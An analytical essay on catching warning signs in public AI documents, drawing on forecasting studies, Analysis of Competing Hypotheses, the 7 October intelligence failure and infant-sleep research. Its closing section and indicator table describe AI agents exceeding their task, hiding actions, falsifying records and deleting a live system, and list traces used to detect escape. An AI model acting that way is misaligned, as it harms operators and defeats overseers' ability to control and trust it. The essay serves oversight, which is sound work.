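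Both studies report Brier scores, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The Canadian forecasts averaged 0.074. Friedman's officials averaged 0.280, so most of them would have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Friedman says he measured quick intuitions. Each official worked alone, answering 30 to 40 questions that someone else had chosen. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, decided which forecasts to make, usually consulted other experts, and had to defend their results to their managers. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability may explain some of the analysts' caution. They also left out forecasts that were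 too vague to score, but when they counted those without numbers as 50% forecasts, the average Brier score was still good, at just under 0.1. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. The questions also differed, so the two Brier scores are not a fair comparison of the Canadian analysts and the NATO officers.

A government could easily have both underconfident analysts and overconfident officials. Mandel and Barnes found that analysts were more underconfident on the subjects that mattered most to policy. An analyst may therefore word an important warning too cautiously, and the official who reads it may be too sure that she already knows the answer. Friedman also found that officials tend to accept whatever statement they are asked about. When he put opposite versions of a question to different people, the average probabilities added up to 110 percent. So in April 1998, officials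 asked "Will the BJP test?" might have given a noticeably higher probability of a test than officials asked "Will the BJP hold back?"

Good average accuracy is little evidence that someone can spot rare dangers. Based on the variance Mandel and Barnes report, either about 40 or about 60 percent of the events in their sample occurred, whereas an evaluator may be looking for four important reports among 2,000. The Canadian forecasts also covered the start of the Arab uprisings, but an average over 1,514 forecasts can't show whether the analysts predicted them. An evaluator who skims a system card by herself and posts her reaction the same afternoon is probably more like Friedman's officials than the Canadian analysts.

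### Why so many AI forecasts were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on global risks and the rest "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions to have an answer. Four of these questions concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI achieved, and the experts 24.6 percent. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

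These four errors are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same general progress in AI drove all four results, and anyone who underestimated it was bound to be wrong on each. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four results, which would have discredited them completely.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers.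 Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

"Almost everyone" may be too strong, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in another survey was 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The AI Futures Project, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, also judges that forecasters were about right on the 2025 benchmarks, though too low on revenue. The main exception among the benchmarks was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low on hacking skill, a capability that matters for safety.

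#### Overlooked evidence or real uncertainty?

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, one that points to a real miss and one that points to hindsight. The first was a mistake in arithmetic. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year. Someone who expects two more points each year will predict 12 percent four years later, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 64. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent on such a curve is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. The scores were public, the calculation is easy, and he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025. Other people also seem to have done better with less information. The survey that Epoch AI describes started from a score of 2 percent, or 24 percent after one new model, and its median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for a year later. If the two surveys scored FrontierMath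 in the same way, this looks like a real miss.

His other reason is a better excuse. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. If each trend was equally likely to continue, the halfway number was a fair average, but it was bound to be wrong whichever one did. It is more useful to give both numbers and say how likely each is, so that readers worried about the faster trend can prepare for it.

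The tournament gives some further support to the claim that people overlooked evidence, because individual forecasters didn't beat a simple formula that extended current trends. But that result covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, so it doesn't show that the formula would have predicted the Olympiad result.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Always expecting faster technological progress would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse. Starting from the current trend and giving a reason for any departure from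 it seems more promising.

These scores don't show what the forecasters had read. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result 2 percent may never have looked at the latest mathematics scores, or may have studied them and expected progress to stall. Telling which happened requires seeing the reasons forecasters gave at the time. A few dozen people in Epoch AI's survey had written down their reasons, which made it possible to investigate what went wrong with the Cybench forecasts.

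## Techniques for checking an analyst's reasoning

An analyst who writes down her reasons before anyone knows the outcome can check them herself or ask a colleague to. Intelligence agencies have turned this habit into structured analytic techniques, written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, Congress required American agencies to use them. The agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, and researchers have properly tested only a few.

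### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and then collecting support for it. The analyst compares several explanations and looks for evidence against each. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, give the eight steps that trainers taught at a British intelligence organisation:

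1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that only one of them can be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them, including assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking the evidence as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis, or as not applicable. Use a double letter if the evidence is particularly compelling.
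4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses, and reconsider the hypotheses themselves.
5. Count the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the lowest total is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few crucial pieces of evidence were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and why you rejected some of them.
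8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

Suppose a technical report says a new AI model scored 60 percent on a test of finding software flaws, up from 20 percent for the previous model. An evaluator thinks of three explanations. The model may really be better, the answers may have leaked into its training data, or the developer may have made the test easier. She finds four relevant passages in the report and rates them.

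| Finding | Better model | Leaked answers | Easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer credits improved training | C | C | C |
| The model does almost as well on questions newer than its training data | C | II | C |
| The model had ten attempts at each question, and the old model had one | C | C | CC |
| The score also rose on a second test, whose rules have not changed | CC | I | I |
| Inconsistency score | 0 | 3 | 1 |

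The analyst deletes the first row because the developer would probably credit its training whatever the real reason. Nothing in the other rows counts against the explanation that the model is better, so that explanation ranks first in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

Bayes' rule can give a different answer. Suppose that, of the last ten sudden jumps she investigated, two came from better models, three from leaked answers and five from easier tests. The next table uses those proportions as starting probabilities, then shows how probable she thinks each finding would be under each explanation.

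| | Better model | Leaked answers | Easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Holds up on new questions | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Ten attempts instead of one | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Second score also rose | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Final probability | 23% | 1% | 76% |

If the findings are independent under each explanation, she can multiply the numbers down each column and scale the three results so that they add up to 100 percent. The product is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.032, for a better model and 0.108 for an easier test, so the easier test is now more than three times as likely.

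The results differ mainly because ACH counts only evidence against a hypothesis. A better model could easily have been given ten attempts, so the ten attempts don't count against that explanation. But they are four times as probable if the developer made the test easier, and ACH leaves this out. Even if she had started with equal probabilities for all three explanations, Bayes' rule would have put the easier test ahead, by 56 to 42 percent. ACH also leaves out the base rates, which widen the gap.

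ACH does not define "consistent" either. Another evaluator might mark the ten attempts as inconsistent with the better-model explanation, because they would be fairly unlikely if it were true. The better-model and easier-test explanations would then tie with one point each.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) only ranks explanations, but the formula for deciding whether to flag a finding requires a probability. For example, a 23 percent chance that a model has become much better at finding software flaws would be well worth a colleague's time to investigate, even though another explanation is more likely.

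### Did it help analysts?

Dhami and colleagues tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly chose half of the analysts to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it on a task. The other half approached the task however they liked and took the course after the experiment.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. They knew the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the region's population. They also had twelve facts about each tribe, such as how many of its members spoke a certain language, and the captive's truthful answers on the same twelve points. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46 percent.

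| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all twelve facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each fact was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how much the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough in several ways but no more accurate. Both groups did only slightly better than guessing, which would have been right about six times in 25.

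Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, but following it would not have helped much. Suppose an analyst marks each of the captive's answers as inconsistent with a tribe (one point) if 25 percent of its members or fewer would have given it, and as highly inconsistent (two points) if 10 percent or fewer would have. All four tribes then score 7. This made the task a harsh test of ACH, but real evidence can be just as evenly balanced, and an analyst using Bayes' rule could still tell the tribes apart.

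The researchers then asked all 50 analysts how probable each of the four tribes was. Each analyst's answers should have added up to 100 percent, but the average total was 154 percent without ACH and 177 percent with it. The answers were off by an average of 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. The analysts who used ACH did worse on both measures, though both differences could be due to chance.

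Simple arithmetic helped much more. Across both groups, the average error was 23 points. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100 percent, which reduced the error to 15 points. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it further, to 9 points. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

Even after the adjustment, the typical analyst did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing and gave every tribe 25 percent, who would have been off by only 13.5 points. The average of all 50 analysts' estimates did beat that. Averaging also ranked the tribes more accurately, which would not have happened if their estimates were random, so the analysts must have known something between them.

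In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts usually receive. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to imagine they were law enforcement analysts and judge, in each of six cases, whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from a background check, in which one answer might be described as "likely", and from two informants with reliability ratings. The cases had no known right answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with the strength that person had assigned to each kind of evidence.

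The ACH group did no better on any of these measures. Some cases came in pairs, with the evidence for the two explanations swapped. Answers within a pair differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a borderline statistically significant difference. People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. A report they had rated as no better than a coin toss moved their scores about a third as much as one they considered certain. Karvetski and Mandel did not measure this in the other group, so ACH may not have caused it. The participants were not analysts, and had only a one-slide introduction to the technique and instructions as they went along.

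Later experiments cast doubt on whether analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, 66 percent weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis, and only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone. The remaining nine people relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, and they were the least likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university saw the same evidence in different layouts. They were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses ran down the side of the matrix than when the hypotheses ran across the top, as they do in ACH.

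#### The case for keeping the matrix

Heuer wrote in 2010 that he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not replicate exactly how intelligence agencies used ACH, and to trust his common sense instead. Other defenders of ACH say that short laboratory tasks miss two benefits of the matrix. It leaves a record of how an analyst reached her conclusion, which a manager can review, and it helps colleagues find exactly where they disagree.

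An audit trail is useful only if it shows how the analyst really reasoned. In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that did not match their own revised matrices. All 16 of the other analysts whose working could be compared with their conclusions reached conclusions that matched it. A manager who checked the ACH users' matrices would therefore have been misled about a third of the time, although she could have asked about the mismatch.

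There is little evidence about how well ACH works in groups. Dhami and colleagues mention one experiment in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH and still showed bias. Every group used it, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it. A shared matrix might help with hidden profiles, because each person would have to enter the facts that only she knew. None of these experiments tested that.

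A stronger objection the defenders could make is that the experiments mostly skipped the first two steps. The researchers gave the analysts a complete list of tribes and all the relevant facts. In real work, thinking of the right hypothesis may be the hardest part, and a technique that helped with it could be valuable even if its scoring rule was poor. The only evidence on this that Dhami and colleagues describe comes from 27 junior engineers. Those who used ACH did not consistently think of more hypotheses than those who used two other techniques, but this is weak evidence because the sample was so small.

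An evaluator could reasonably keep the list of hypotheses and the search for contrary evidence but replace the scoring rule. She could ask how probable a finding would be if a hypothesis were true, rather than whether the finding is consistent with it.

### An hour of training

Between 2011 and 2015, American intelligence agencies sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments. Each year, volunteers could answer 100 to 150 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment within the tournaments in which randomly chosen forecasters received less than an hour of training in probability. Their Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of forecasters without training.

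The tournaments used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance and it happens, her forecast was 0.3 too low for the event happening and 0.3 too high for it not happening, so her score is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. The version in the Canadian and NATO studies counts only one of these errors and would give 0.09. A 10 percent improvement would lower the 0.18 to about 0.16, the score she would have received for a forecast of 71.5 percent.

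That is a small gain, but it is worthwhile for an hour's work, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for ACH. The training helped in all four years, in tests with hundreds of people forecasting real events. It taught several skills together, including how to use base rates, update beliefs and recognise common biases. In the last year, forecasters reported which principles they had used. Starting from a comparison class (a set of similar past cases) was associated with better accuracy, but using the advice about politics was not. Forecasters chose which principles to use, so this is only a correlation.

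Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, working in teams, and grouping the best forecasters together all made people's probabilities more accurate. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winning project combined these methods with better formulas for merging forecasts, and did better than a simple average of the crowd.

Three evaluators on a small safety team could each write down the probability that a finding matters before they discuss it, then average their estimates. This is better than voting when the danger is serious. If one evaluator says 60 percent and the other two say 5 percent, a majority vote would dismiss the finding, but the average is 23 percent, which would easily justify a second look.

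### Questions nobody has asked

Forecasting training and averaging improve the answer to a question somebody has already asked. They would have done little to help the evaluator who thought the compression table was about costs. If her two colleagues had made the same assumption, averaging their estimates with hers would still have produced an estimate of how much money compression saves. ACH might have helped if its first step had led her to a different explanation of why the table mattered. Other techniques are more directly aimed at finding such an explanation.

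In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists everything that must be true for her judgment to hold. For each item, she asks why she believes it and what could make it false. The evaluator's team believed that the developer could watch for misuse and close accounts. If they had listed what this belief depended on, the list would have included "the model runs on a company's computers". Anyone who then saw the compression table would have had a good chance of noticing that this assumption was no longer true.

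The closest evidence comes from the first year of the forecasting tournaments. Besides the probability course, Chang and colleagues tested a course that resembled the intelligence agencies' training. It taught people to challenge assumptions, identify the main causes of an event, and imagine the best and worst cases. The 113 people who took it scored 11 percent better than the 152 without training, and about as well as the 119 who took the probability course. This is encouraging, but the course also taught people to make their probabilities add up and to avoid overcorrecting, so the improvement may not have come from checking assumptions.

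A written assumption can go out of date, as Israel's assumption about Egypt's aircraft did before the 1973 war. A useful list of assumptions would therefore include the date when somebody last checked each one.

In a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team supposes that a plan or judgment has already failed, and everyone writes down reasons why. The evaluator's team might suppose that, a year from now, somebody has used the new model to shut down a water utility without the model's developer knowing. To explain why the developer didn't know, the team would soon have to consider whether the attacker had run the model on his own computer.

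A premortem makes deliberate use of the tendency behind hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's experiment, students thought a fact was more relevant when they believed they knew the outcome it helped to explain. Imagining an outcome could have a similar effect and draw attention to passages that people would otherwise skim, but it could do this equally well for a disaster that will never happen. The experiment is only indirect evidence for premortems, and it gives no reason to think they make probability estimates more accurate. A team should treat the results as possibilities to investigate, and estimate their likelihood separately.

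"Consider the opposite" is quicker. The analyst asks herself how she would have judged the evidence if it had pointed the other way, or why her conclusion might be wrong. Dhami and colleagues consider this technique better tested than ACH. They cite a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which the technique made people less inclined to dismiss evidence that contradicted their views. They also cite work showing that people's probability estimates are more coherent and accurate when the question mentions both possibilities. Mentioning both could help with the problem Friedman found, that officials tend to accept whichever statement they are asked about.

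Considering the opposite of a claim is less likely to reveal something entirely new. For example, the opposite of "compression will save a lot of money" is "compression will save little money", and neither concerns water utilities. The evaluator would have to apply the technique to a broader claim, such as "this table matters only for costs".

### The devil's advocate before 7 October

An organisation can also assign someone to disagree. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit, known as the devil's advocate unit, to challenge its assessments. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. It and other attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

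The unit had challenged the prevailing view, as it was meant to. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which summarises a report by Israel's Channel 12, describes four warnings by the head of the unit. He sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and made his case at an annual intelligence conference on the 26th and at a meeting with the head of military intelligence the next day. Most analysts believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, but he argued that it would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

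This account relies on a letter the officer wrote in December, after the attack, but he gave dates for papers that other people had received. His warnings were right about the most important point and challenged the assumption that misled his colleagues. They were also general. In the passages The Times of Israel quotes, he explained why Hamas might fight but did not predict an invasion or say when one would come.

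Other people had more specific evidence. The army had reportedly had a Hamas plan for invading southern Israel, codenamed Jericho Wall, for more than a year. In July 2023 a junior officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a recent Hamas exercise closely followed the plan. A superior called it "totally imaginative". Lawfare describes a later report on Hamas's training in which the unit warned that Hamas meant to take 200 to 250 hostages.

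The devil's advocate had identified a reason for Hamas to attack, and Unit 8200 had evidence of how it would do so. Together these would have been more convincing than either alone. But the invasion plan reportedly never reached the top military and political leaders, some of whom had received the devil's advocate's papers. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* says that staff circulated single-source reports without context. It cites a former head of the devil's advocate unit, who thinks a strategic warning must draw on all available sources to be credible.

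#### Drills on Telegram

Some of the evidence was public. *Hamas practiced in plain sight, posting video of mock attack*, by Biesecker and El Deeb, describes a two-minute video that Hamas posted on 12 September 2023. In it, fighters blow up a replica of the border gate, drive through in pickup trucks, and move from building to building in a full-scale model of an Israeli town. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a BBC team later found footage of four such exercises on Telegram. The first took place in December 2020 and the last 25 days before the attack.

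At least one expert knew about the videos. Michael Milshtein, who used to run the military intelligence department responsible for the Palestinian territories, said he had seen them but that the scale of the attack still surprised him (Los Angeles Times, 2023). The videos were easy to explain as propaganda, which armed groups often make to look strong. Three of the four exercises had also passed without an invasion. The last one was nearly four months earlier in the year than usual, but the NZ Herald points out that this made it coincide with the anniversary of Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza.

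Even so, a rule of strengthening the border for a month after each exercise would have produced only three false alarms in almost three years. That seems bearable when a missed attack could kill so many people. But the rule is easy to think of now, and Israel had other borders and many other signs to worry about.

On the night before the October 2023 attack, Israeli intelligence noticed unusual activity in Gaza. A military intelligence investigation quoted by Israel Hayom (2026) found that people had taken it for an exercise, or for a response to an attack they thought Israel was preparing. Analysts in 1973 had explained the Egyptian and Syrian build-ups in the same two ways, and half a century of institutional doubt had not stopped their successors from repeating the mistake.

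#### Why official dissent is easy to ignore

A devil's advocate has a credibility problem because everyone knows that his job is to disagree. If he would argue that war is coming whatever the evidence, his warning is as probable in a quiet month as in a dangerous one. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so the warning alone should not change a listener's mind. She may still learn something from his arguments, but only by examining them, and she may stop doing that after several years of warnings that were not followed by war.

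A dissenting analyst can make his dissent more informative by admitting when he has tried to build a case and failed. His listeners would then have reason to take notice when he says he believes his own argument. Publishing his record within the organisation would also help. Four warnings in a week mean much more from an officer who seldom raises the alarm than from one who does so every month, and the public reports do not show which kind of officer gave the four warnings.

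The Israeli case shows that a devil's advocate can see past a shared assumption, but that this is not enough if nobody has to respond. This one failure doesn't prove that devil's advocacy is useless, especially as its successes would probably stay secret. A safety team that appoints a devil's advocate could require anyone who rejects the advocate's argument to write down why, and what evidence would change their mind.

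## Organised monitoring of public documents

A rule that somebody must answer a warning works only if an organisation enforces it. An organisation can also decide in advance who will read each document, what they should look for and whom they should tell. American intelligence agencies have done this for military threats since the late 1940s, and much of their method applies to public documents.

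### Indicator lists

Grabo's textbook *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), which was secret until 2002, distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is something a country might do before it attacks, such as calling up reservists. An indication is evidence that the country is actually doing it, such as a report that a particular army called up its reservists on Tuesday. An indication suggests what may happen but doesn't make it certain.

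Analysts drew their indicators from three kinds of knowledge. They knew from logic and history what any army has to do before a war, such as moving supplies forward and putting its troops on alert. Knowledge of a particular country's military doctrine let them be more specific, and they could split "mobilises its forces" into a dozen separate items. They also studied what the country had done in practice during recent crises. The Soviet preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, led analysts to refine several items on their lists. They learned more from a crisis that ended in war than from one that didn't, because without a war nobody could be sure which moves had been preparations.

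Even before a major war, a country will take only a small fraction of the steps on a long list of warning signs, and outsiders will notice only some of those. A mostly blank list therefore offers little reassurance. Every crisis also includes moves that nobody thought to list.

For someone reading technical reports, the main benefit of a list of indicators is that she decides what would matter before she sees a mundane explanation for it. Readers of public documents often don't know whom to tell about a finding, as military analysts can be assumed to, so their list needs a column naming the person to contact.

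| Observable | Why it matters | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A model that anyone can download, and run on one desktop computer, keeps nine-tenths of a larger model's score on a test of a dangerous ability | Nobody can watch for misuse or close accounts | The regulator of whatever the ability threatens, such as water utilities |
| An agent reached a computer, network or account that its task did not require | Other test environments may have the same weakness | The person who can pause evaluations at each organisation that runs similar ones |
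| A model hid an action or falsified a record, even once | Checks that rely on the model's own account may be wrong | Whoever approves those checks |
| A developer matches the leading models using only chips that export rules allow | The rules may delay rivals less than planned | The officials who write the rules |
| A test, safeguard or warning in the last report is missing from the new one | The developer may have dropped a protection or had a bad result | The developer first, then a regulator if no answer comes |
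| Serious misbehaviour appeared only after the developer's safety checks had ended | Other short checks may miss it too | Whoever decides how long the checks last |

Each observable is something two readers could agree on. "Worrying behaviour" would be useless as an observable, because an evaluator who thinks a table is about costs won't be worried by it. The nine-tenths threshold is a judgment, and a team that got too many flags could raise it.

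Most of these entries come from cases that people have already missed or nearly missed, so the list is better suited to catching a repeat of 2026 than something new. The remedy is to work out what a given harm would require, whether or not it has ever happened, as the military analysts did with logic and history. I would be wary of any list without an entry for anything a document's authors call unexpected.

 

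### A monthly routine

Suppose a small team wants to cover 100 technical reports a month, along with the filings and system cards that bear on them.

Organised monitoring starts by assigning every document to a named reader, chosen by document type and language. Someone who reads Chinese takes the Chinese reports, and a former regulator takes the filings. This prevents documents from going unread because everyone assumes a colleague is reading them. The 100 reports alone would take one person most of a month to read.

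Before the reader starts, a computer compares the document with its previous version and marks what has changed. This helps with reading and flagging, since investors have overlooked information contained in changes to company filings. The comparison also reveals deletions, such as a safeguard that the developer has stopped mentioning, which a search for alarming words would miss.

The reader then logs each finding together with its implication. For the compression table, the entry might read:

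- **Finding:** page 112, a compressed copy keeps 94 percent of the score on a test of finding flaws in control software.
- **Implication:** people can use this ability on their own computers, where nobody can close their accounts.
- **Would matter more if:** the utilities that run this software are slow to update it.
- **Chance that it matters:** 30 percent.

Having to write the second line helps an evaluator correct her interpretation, or at least lets colleagues see a bad one, such as "the model will be cheaper to run". In the third line she names a fact she doesn't have, which prepares for the combining step. A colleague who knows the water regulator's filing can then search the log for entries that need it, much as Swanson started from a disease and looked for the missing half of an argument.

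Once a month the team rereads the whole log. Grabo thought the most accurate warnings usually came from this kind of continuing review of weeks or months of information. She wanted some analysts to do nothing else, because colleagues who handle each day's new information have no time for it. In 1962, one group of American analysts studying Soviet behaviour over Berlin worked largely separately from another studying Latin America until shortly before the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hardly anyone asked whether the odd Soviet behaviour was connected to Cuba. A shared log would have given them a place to raise the question, though someone would still have had to think of it.

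The team sends the few strongest items to a named decision-maker, who has to reply in writing by a set date that she will act, that she won't and why, or that she needs to know more. This repairs the last step and makes the later review fairer, because reviewers can examine her reply. Langan Riekhof and Lin complain that reviews concentrate on failures of warning, which lets policymakers avoid blame for their own inaction. They want reviewers to ask why nobody heeded a warning or made a contingency plan.

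Finally, the team scores the warnings it gave and the ones it missed. It can grade the analysis, delivery and response separately, as Ikani does, so that a good warning nobody heeded doesn't count against the analyst. Missed warnings are harder to score because nobody knows what the team missed, but the team can estimate the number with a method ecologists use to count fish in a pond. Two readers go through the same 100 reports without consulting each other. Say one logs 30 findings, the other logs 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reader found 60 percent of the first reader's findings, so her 24 are probably about 60 percent of everything there is to find, which puts the total at about 40. Together the readers logged 36 different findings, so they probably both missed about four.

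This estimate is too low if the readers tend to overlook the same things, as people with the same training do. It also covers all findings worth logging, most of which will turn out not to matter. Scoring can show the team which step is failing and whether its threshold is too high, but it doesn't fix the step.

### What pooled studies showed about infant deaths

There is good evidence from medicine that pooling public findings can reveal a danger early. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the unexpected death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause. For decades, many books on infant care advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which we now know greatly increases the risk of SIDS. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) asked when doctors could have learned this from published studies.

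An early warning came in 1944, when Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noted that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down. A campaign against front sleeping followed. A year later a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with blankets and with a rubber sheet, and found that only the rubber sheet reduced the oxygen in the air they breathed. He rejected the suffocation theory, and the campaign soon ended. His experiment was evidence against suffocation, but it did not explain why so many of the babies who died had been lying face down.

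Gilbert and colleagues found 83 books and pamphlets from 1940 to 2002 that recommended a sleeping position for babies. A substantial share of those published between 1954 and 1988 favoured the front. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. He later made the plausible but untested argument that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit.

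They then gathered the 40 studies that had compared babies who died with living babies from the same community, and pooled their results in order of publication. By 1970, after only two studies, the combined result was statistically significant. The odds of sleeping on the front rather than the back were 2.93 times as high among the babies who died. Because SIDS is rare, this means that babies who slept on their fronts had roughly three times the risk. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 7.47, so the true risk could have been anywhere from slightly higher to about seven times as high.

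A reader in 1970 would have had reasons to doubt the two studies. In the one from Northern Ireland, only 7 percent of the babies who died usually slept on their fronts, compared with 4 percent of the living ones, so front sleeping could explain few of the deaths. In the one from London, coroners recorded the position in which dead babies were found, while health visitors recorded how living babies slept. Because babies can roll over, these records may not be comparable. The 1970 date also depends on comparing front sleeping with back sleeping alone. When Gilbert and colleagues compared it with all other positions, the result did not become significant until 1986, after five studies.

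More evidence emerged piecemeal. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) lists studies from nine countries and territories between 1970 and 1991, including New Zealand, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. None of the books in the British collection favoured putting babies to sleep on their fronts after 1988, but they did not consistently recommend the back until 1995. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review of preventable risks from 1970 might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

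These researchers knew which risk factor to look at, but a team in 1970 would have had to review many. If 20 of them were harmless, about one would have looked dangerous by chance at the usual level of significance. But a false alarm would have done little harm. Parents would have put babies on their backs, as many already did, and the case for putting them on their fronts was only a theory. When a precaution has so little downside, the threshold for acting should be low, so I think the estimate of 1970 holds despite this objection, even if the number of deaths is uncertain.

 

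The advice also weakened the evidence that it was harmful. As front sleeping became more common among living babies, the measured risk fell, probably because the families most likely to follow medical advice had a low risk of SIDS anyway. The pooled odds ratio was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later studies. A similar effect could mislead a team that monitors AI. If the most careful developers are the first to adopt a new kind of test environment, its safety record will make it look safer than it is.

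### Watching for AI loss of control

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined whether outsiders could use open-source intelligence to detect AI systems acting outside human direction. It drew on interviews with 14 practitioners from fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation, human rights investigation and AI safety.

They consider two dangers. An agent might escape from its environment and acquire resources, or a system that an institution has authorised might go beyond what its operators intended. They would concentrate on authorised systems first, because that danger requires no new abilities. Their example is an Amazon coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

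The table paraphrases their 12 observable traces, with their ratings of how feasible each is to detect and how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of AI disobeying or manipulating people | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High |
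| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of a system | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked passwords and keys | High | Medium |
| AI incident databases | High | Medium |
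| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity that never pauses or is too fast for a person | Medium | Low |

Only some of these, such as transcripts, purchasing records, code repositories and incident databases, are documents that an outsider can open. Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to the companies that run AI models the most reliable place to detect a problem. They say that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but also that the cloud companies are the ones who can see it. An independent monitor would probably need those companies' help.

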